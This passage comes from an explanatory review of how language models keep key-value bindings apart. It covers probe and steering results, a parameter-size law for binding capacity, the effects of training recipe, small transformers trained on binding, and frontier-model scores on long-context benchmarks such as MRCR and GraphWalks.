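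Probe accuracy on wrong answers varied widely between models. It was 0.65 for OPT-1.3B but only 0.08 for Pythia-410M. It was higher in an easier version with four pairs and no filler, ranging from 0.47 to 0.80 across eight models, where a random pick would score 0.25. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports 0.73 for gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model.

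A control shows that the probe does more than detect which tasks are in the text. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each entity in turn. On average, the probe named that entity's task about half the time. A probe that detected only which tasks were present would have been right one time in eight.

They also tried to correct the errors by pushing the activation at the final token away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two differed. Unlike Gong's intervention, this didn't require knowing the right answer. With six pairs and 256 tokens of filler, accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%.

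Random pushes of the same size repaired far fewer errors. But the correction also made some right answers wrong, up to 36% of them in one model.

The improvement shows the probe's answers were often better than the model's, but it doesn't prove the model failed at the last step. A strong enough push towards a word can make a model output it, whatever caused the original error. When the researchers pushed towards the known right answer, they repaired nearly all the errors in most models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

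Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models just two key-value pairs, each followed by filler, and asked for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong value, a probe on its final layer found the right one 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler and 39% with 512. The researchers compare this with a 2% chance of guessing correctly among about 50 candidate words. That baseline is too low for a test of binding, because the right answer was always the first value, so a probe could identify it without any information about which key it belonged to.

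The patching results give better evidence of where errors arise. Copying activations from successful runs into failed ones suggested that late attention layers restored the right binding and late feed-forward layers damaged it. The pattern appeared in three model families. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so any damage it does must come after the model has gathered its information. This is the best evidence that readout interference affects bindings between keys and values, although the test used only two bindings and models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters.

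A probe that finds the right answer more often than the model does doesn't show that the model's final step discards information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose a model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, so it is wrong whenever B is right. But you can always tell the right answer from B's score, so the information has reached the output. The model fails only because it picks the answer with the highest score.

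To look for a real loss, they trained one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final activations and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible tasks. On 193 wrong answers with six pairs in the text, the activation decoder found the right task 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, so the activations showed no advantage. But picking one of the six listed tasks at random would give 17%, so neither decoder could read the bindings well enough to reveal a loss.

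## Do larger or differently trained models bind more?

Larger models usually keep more facts apart, but how much extra parameters help varies widely between model families. Training matters too. A tiny network trained only on binding can learn to handle a few pairs, about as many as some general-purpose models thousands of times its size.

### A size law for small models

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared K50, the load at which recall has fallen halfway to chance, with the number of parameters, N. For 11 models of at most 3 billion parameters, the best fit was

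K50 = c × N^0.82

where c is a constant. Size accounted for 73% of the variation in K50, with both on logarithmic scales. Under this law, doubling the parameters multiplies K50 by 2^0.82, or about 1.8, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^0.82, or about 6.6.

The exponent's confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so a tenfold increase could multiply K50 by anything from 4.7 to 18. The 11 models aren't independent cases, because they come from only four families and members of a family share much of their training. Leaving out one family at a time gave exponents between 0.76 and 1.09. The researchers also didn't predict the law before collecting the data.

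The link with size doesn't depend on the choice of the halfway mark. Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured the area under each recall curve, which let them include a twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, whose K50 lay beyond the largest load tested. The area rose with size roughly as N^0.33. Because the area covers only the loads tested, it can't keep growing as K50 can, so this exponent shouldn't be read as another estimate of the 0.82 for K50.

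### How far the law can stretch

The law predicts a K50 of about 11 pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 3,000 for one with a trillion. The second figure is little better than a guess, because the interval for the exponent allows K50 to grow by about 100 to 5,700 times over a thousandfold increase in size. Individual models can also differ widely from the prediction. For OPT-1.3B, the law predicts a K50 of about 13, but the measured value was 38.

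Below about 55 million parameters, the law predicts a K50 of less than one pair, which is impossible because recall is measured relative to the model's own accuracy with one pair and can only fall from there. The true relationship must therefore depart from the law at small sizes, and it may also do so at large ones.

Even within the tested range, a model ten times larger may not hold 6.6 times as many pairs reliably. The same exponent would apply at every performance level if all the curves were equally steep, but models with a higher K50 tended to have shallower curves. For example, a hypothetical model might have a K50 of 5 and a steepness β of 1.5, while one ten times larger has a K50 of 33 and a β of 1. K50 is then 6.6 times higher in the larger model, but the load at which 90% of performance remains rises only from 1.2 to 3.7 pairs, or about threefold.

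### Size helps some families more than others

Ravulapalli and Chadha's broader test, which included models of up to 12 billion parameters, gives a different picture. It used the cruder measure, k\*. Pythia is an older family, and Qwen2.5 is a newer one:

| Parameters | k\* for Pythia | k\* for Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 billion | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 to 1.5 billion | 4 | 10 |
| 2.8 to 3 billion | 6 | 24 or more |
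| 6.9 to 7 billion | 4 | 16 |
| 12 billion | 4 | – |

The largest Pythia model in the table has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. The size law predicts a sixteenfold rise in capacity, but k\* rose only from 3 to 4, and values this low are only weak evidence of binding. In Qwen2.5, k\* rose at least eightfold between half a billion and 3 billion parameters. It then fell at 7 billion, which illustrates how rough single values of k\* are.

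The two families differ in their training recipe, a loose term for the data, the tokenizer, the optimiser and details of the architecture. Ravulapalli and Chadha split the models by whether their recipes dated from before 2023. The median k\* was 3 for the 17 older models and 16 for the 12 newer ones. After they accounted for similarities within model families, the interval for the difference was 10 to 13.

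These medians probably exaggerate the effect of the recipe, because the newer models were also larger. Eight of the 12 newer models had about 7 billion parameters, and four of those eight were versions of one model, OLMo-2-7B. Only three of the 17 older models had more than 3 billion parameters. Two of them, both Pythia models, had a k\* of 4, while OPT-6.7B reached the limit of 24. One of the newer models, OLMoE, had a k\* of only 6.

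Comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 at similar sizes avoids this problem. The two were level at half a billion parameters, but at 3 billion Qwen2.5's k\* was at least four times as high. This suggests that the recipe affects how much a model gains from being larger, although comparing two families can't show which part of the recipe is responsible.

Extra directions alone don't seem to explain the gap between the newer and older models. The newer models' entity vectors used only about a third more directions, but their median k\* was five times as high. This is weak evidence because nobody can check the direction counts.

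### Why the recipe effect disappears in the smaller set

Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted size and training recipe together in the 11 models behind the size law and found no detectable effect of recipe. A newer recipe was associated with a K50 about 13% higher, but the interval ran from 41% lower to 44% higher. The exponent for size stayed at 0.82.

Only three of these 11 models were trained with newer recipes: SmolLM2-360M, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison leaves out the newer models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, where the gap in the broader test was widest. At half a billion parameters, there was no gap between Qwen2.5 and Pythia in the broader test either. A recipe that mainly helps larger models would produce both results.

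The measures also differ, since K50 can take any value, while k\* depends on which loads the researchers tested and stops at 24. The two test setups also gave conflicting results for some models, such as OPT-1.3B. The Pythia results still fit the size law poorly, because k\* only doubled between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, while the law predicts an almost fivefold rise. Full recall curves for older and newer models of 7 to 12 billion parameters would show whether the recipe effect is real at that size.

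Training after pretraining seems to matter less. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo-2-7B after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and in its final form. Its k\* was 16 at all four stages. The full recall curves could still differ, because k\* is only the point where recall crosses one threshold.

The pretraining data is a more promising explanation. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), who compared matched pairs of models with and without extra training on code. Code training improved the models' ability to track entities, while training them to be better assistants gave no consistent benefit. Code may help because programs repeatedly assign values to names and use them later. But the comparison did not measure how many bindings a model can hold.

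### Training a small network only on binding

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained transformers from scratch on the binding task. A network with 5 million parameters could learn about 3.7 pairs. They interpolated this figure from the share of training runs that succeeded at each number of pairs.

Comparing the trained network's 3.7 with the size law's prediction means little. The law predicts a K50 of 0.14 for a network this small, and although 3.7 is 26 times as high, 0.14 is one of the impossible values below one pair. K50 also describes how recall falls in a finished model that had no special training for the task, while the 3.7 describes what a network can learn when trained only on that task.

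The result still helps separate the effects of architecture and training. If a 5-million-parameter transformer can learn to keep three or four pairs apart, neither the transformer design nor a shortage of parameters can easily explain why Pythia-12B, which is 2,400 times larger, did so badly (k\* = 4). Its training on ordinary text probably put little pressure on it to learn a method that works on lists of arbitrary pairs. The N-back experiments support this explanation, since two-layer transformers trained on that task were nearly perfect while much larger pretrained models struggled.

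Each extra pair makes the task much slower to learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how many steps networks of 1.3 to 5 million parameters needed before they first succeeded, using two independent programs. The median number of steps was roughly

766 × K^2.58 in one program and 667 × K^2.12 in the other

Doubling the number of pairs therefore takes between four and six times as many steps. The first formula gives about 4,600 steps for two pairs and 27,000 for four, and the second gives about 2,900 and 13,000. The exact exponent is uncertain. At eight pairs, the second program had only two successful runs, and without them its exponent falls to 1.7.

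These medians leave out the runs that didn't learn the task before training stopped. If 40 of 100 runs learn it, the median of those 40 is the time when the 20th succeeded. The median of all 100 is the time when the 50th succeeds, which would come after training stopped, if at all. The formulas therefore underestimate the typical time whenever many runs fail. This bias could make the exponent too low or too high, depending on how the failures vary with load.

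The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other random choices in training, also has a large effect. Across 24 seeds, the variance in success rates was nine times what it would be if every seed had the same chance of success. One network's failure is therefore weak evidence that its design can't do the task.

We can't tell from these results how much training it would take to raise K50 in a large pretrained model, which has to learn many things besides binding. But training on artificial pairs can help with other tasks. *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (2024), which Ravulapalli and Chadha cite, reports that training on synthetic lists of numerical keys and values improved models' answers to questions about several documents.

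### Which training conditions produce binding IDs

The networks in Li and Webb's November 2026 experiments learned binding IDs when their training data was varied enough. They studied the causes in more detail with a related task, in which a network has to continue a pattern. Given "cup tree cup dog lamp", the network should produce "dog", and given "cup tree tree dog lamp", it should produce "lamp".

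A network can solve this by representing each word's role in the pattern, whatever the word is, or by learning which particular words tend to come where. To tell the two apart, Li and Webb changed the network's internal representation of the third word's role and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other pattern requires. A high flip rate means the network relies on abstract roles, much as a model with binding IDs relies on abstract tags.

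| What the researchers varied | Least varied training | Flip rate | Most varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words confined to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The row on the number of examples is the least informative, because networks trained on 200 examples never learned to handle new ones. In the more surprising row, on confined words, the networks were almost always right on new examples of the kind they had trained on, whether or not they used abstract roles. But with a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained on confined words failed when the researchers reversed the words' usual roles, while those trained on unconfined words still did well. A model can therefore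 score highly on a familiar kind of text and still lack a general method for keeping words and roles together.

Longer training can make up for a lack of variety. With 50 or 100 different words, the flip rate was low when a network first reached 95% accuracy but rose sharply if training continued long after that.

Extra parameters can delay a network's reliance on abstract roles when the data allows a statistical shortcut. On the task with 50 words, a network with 86 million parameters had a flip rate of zero when its accuracy first levelled off at a high level. It needed about 6.5 times as many training steps before it relied on abstract roles. A network with only half a million parameters learned the task more slowly, but its flip rate was already 96% by the time it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut, so it had to learn the general method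 of using abstract roles.

Changing the architecture had much less effect. Li and Webb removed transformer features that might seem essential for this kind of computation, for example by making each attention layer use the same vector as query, key and value. Every altered version still had a flip rate of about 90% or more. A plain feed-forward network reached 100%, but took about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

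These experiments show when a mechanism appears, but not how many bindings it can support, because the pattern task had only two roles and the binding task only two pairs. Architecture may matter more when there are more bindings to track, since a model with a fixed-size state can run out of room. Ravulapalli and Chadha also cite Li and Merrill (2026), whose closely matched transformers and hybrid models differed in how well they tracked entities.

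### How well current frontier models do

The leading laboratories don't publish K50 for their models, but they do report scores on long texts with many similar items. One such test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), in which the model receives a long artificial conversation and has to reproduce one particular piece of it. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The conversation contains several poems about tapirs, so the model can find the right one only by its position among them. The hardest common version has eight similar items.

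Scores on this version rose quickly during 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at a million tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the following:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

OpenAI gave no Claude or Gemini scores for comparison. Anthropic introduced newer models on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and OpenAI did the same on 17 November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so the best scores may now be higher.

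Eight similar items are few to keep apart, so MRCR mainly tests how well a model handles order and length. It shows that a frontier model can pick out the right one of eight near-identical items even when up to a million tokens of other text surround them, but not how the same model would do with 800.

GraphWalks is closer to a test of heavy load. The text lists the links in a large network of nodes, and the model has to answer questions about them. The "parents" version asks which nodes link directly to a given node. The breadth-first search version asks the model to start at one node and follow the links outwards, so it needs several lookups in a row. Scores combine missed nodes and wrongly included ones on a scale up to 100. The website Agentpedia summarises the results from the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic (2026) published on 9 June:

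| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents version at a million tokens. A text that long must contain thousands of links, all in the same format, so this model can find the right ones among far more than the 64 pairs in the K50 experiments. The lower score for the search is consistent with small error rates adding up over many lookups that must all succeed. But the search also requires the model to keep track of where it has already been, so failed lookups may not account for all the lost points.

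It is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the progress came from size, because the laboratories keep the models' sizes and training data secret. These models can also reason in writing before they answer, while the models in the K50 experiments had to give the answer as their next token. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which makes the comparison with the small models even less exact.

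### Reasoning, notes and tools

Written reasoning can split one question that needs many bindings into several that need one each. Suppose a text gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. A model that answers immediately must find all three values and add them in a single step. If it reasons in writing first, it can write the values down one at a time and then add the three numbers it has written, which reduces the load in the final step from 50 to three.

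The model still has to find each value in the full list, so reasoning doesn't make an individual lookup easier. If it writes down the wrong value, later steps will use that value. Looking up each value three times and taking the majority would raise accuracy from 90% to 97% if the errors were independent. But a model that confuses two similar names will probably confuse them every time, in which case repeating the lookup doesn't help.

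Earlier evidence is mixed, which fits this account. Training a vision model to write down the coordinates of one object at a time eliminated its binding errors. But in Wang and Sun's 2025 test with repeatedly updated keys, reasoning models mostly did no better than ordinary ones, even though working through the keys a few at a time should have helped. Perhaps the reasoning models didn't break the task up this way, or they did but made the same mistakes.

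A model can also keep notes outside its context, saving a fact when it reads it and searching for it by name later. OpenAI added such a feature to Codex, its coding tool, in September 2026. When a long session fills the context window, the usual method is to summarise everything so far, which can lose details such as why a fix failed. With the new feature, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier ones. OpenAI describes the feature but gives no scores with and without it.

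When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it measured how much keeping notes in files helped models play Slay the Spire, a card game in which each choice affects later battles. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of the older Claude Opus 4.8, so stronger models may make better use of notes. But the game doesn't isolate binding, and the notes could have helped by recording good strategies rather than by keeping facts apart.

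If notes work as intended, they should keep the error rate from rising as the number of facts grows, though not bring it to zero. Suppose a model saves each fact as it reads it and gets 95% of them right, about what many of the small models scored with a single pair. A file of 100 facts will contain about five mistakes, and a file of 1,000 about 50. When the text has a regular format, a program can avoid even these mistakes. For example, a model can write a short script that looks up a setting in a configuration file by name. The script works equally well for ten settings or ten thousand, as long as the model gives it the right name.
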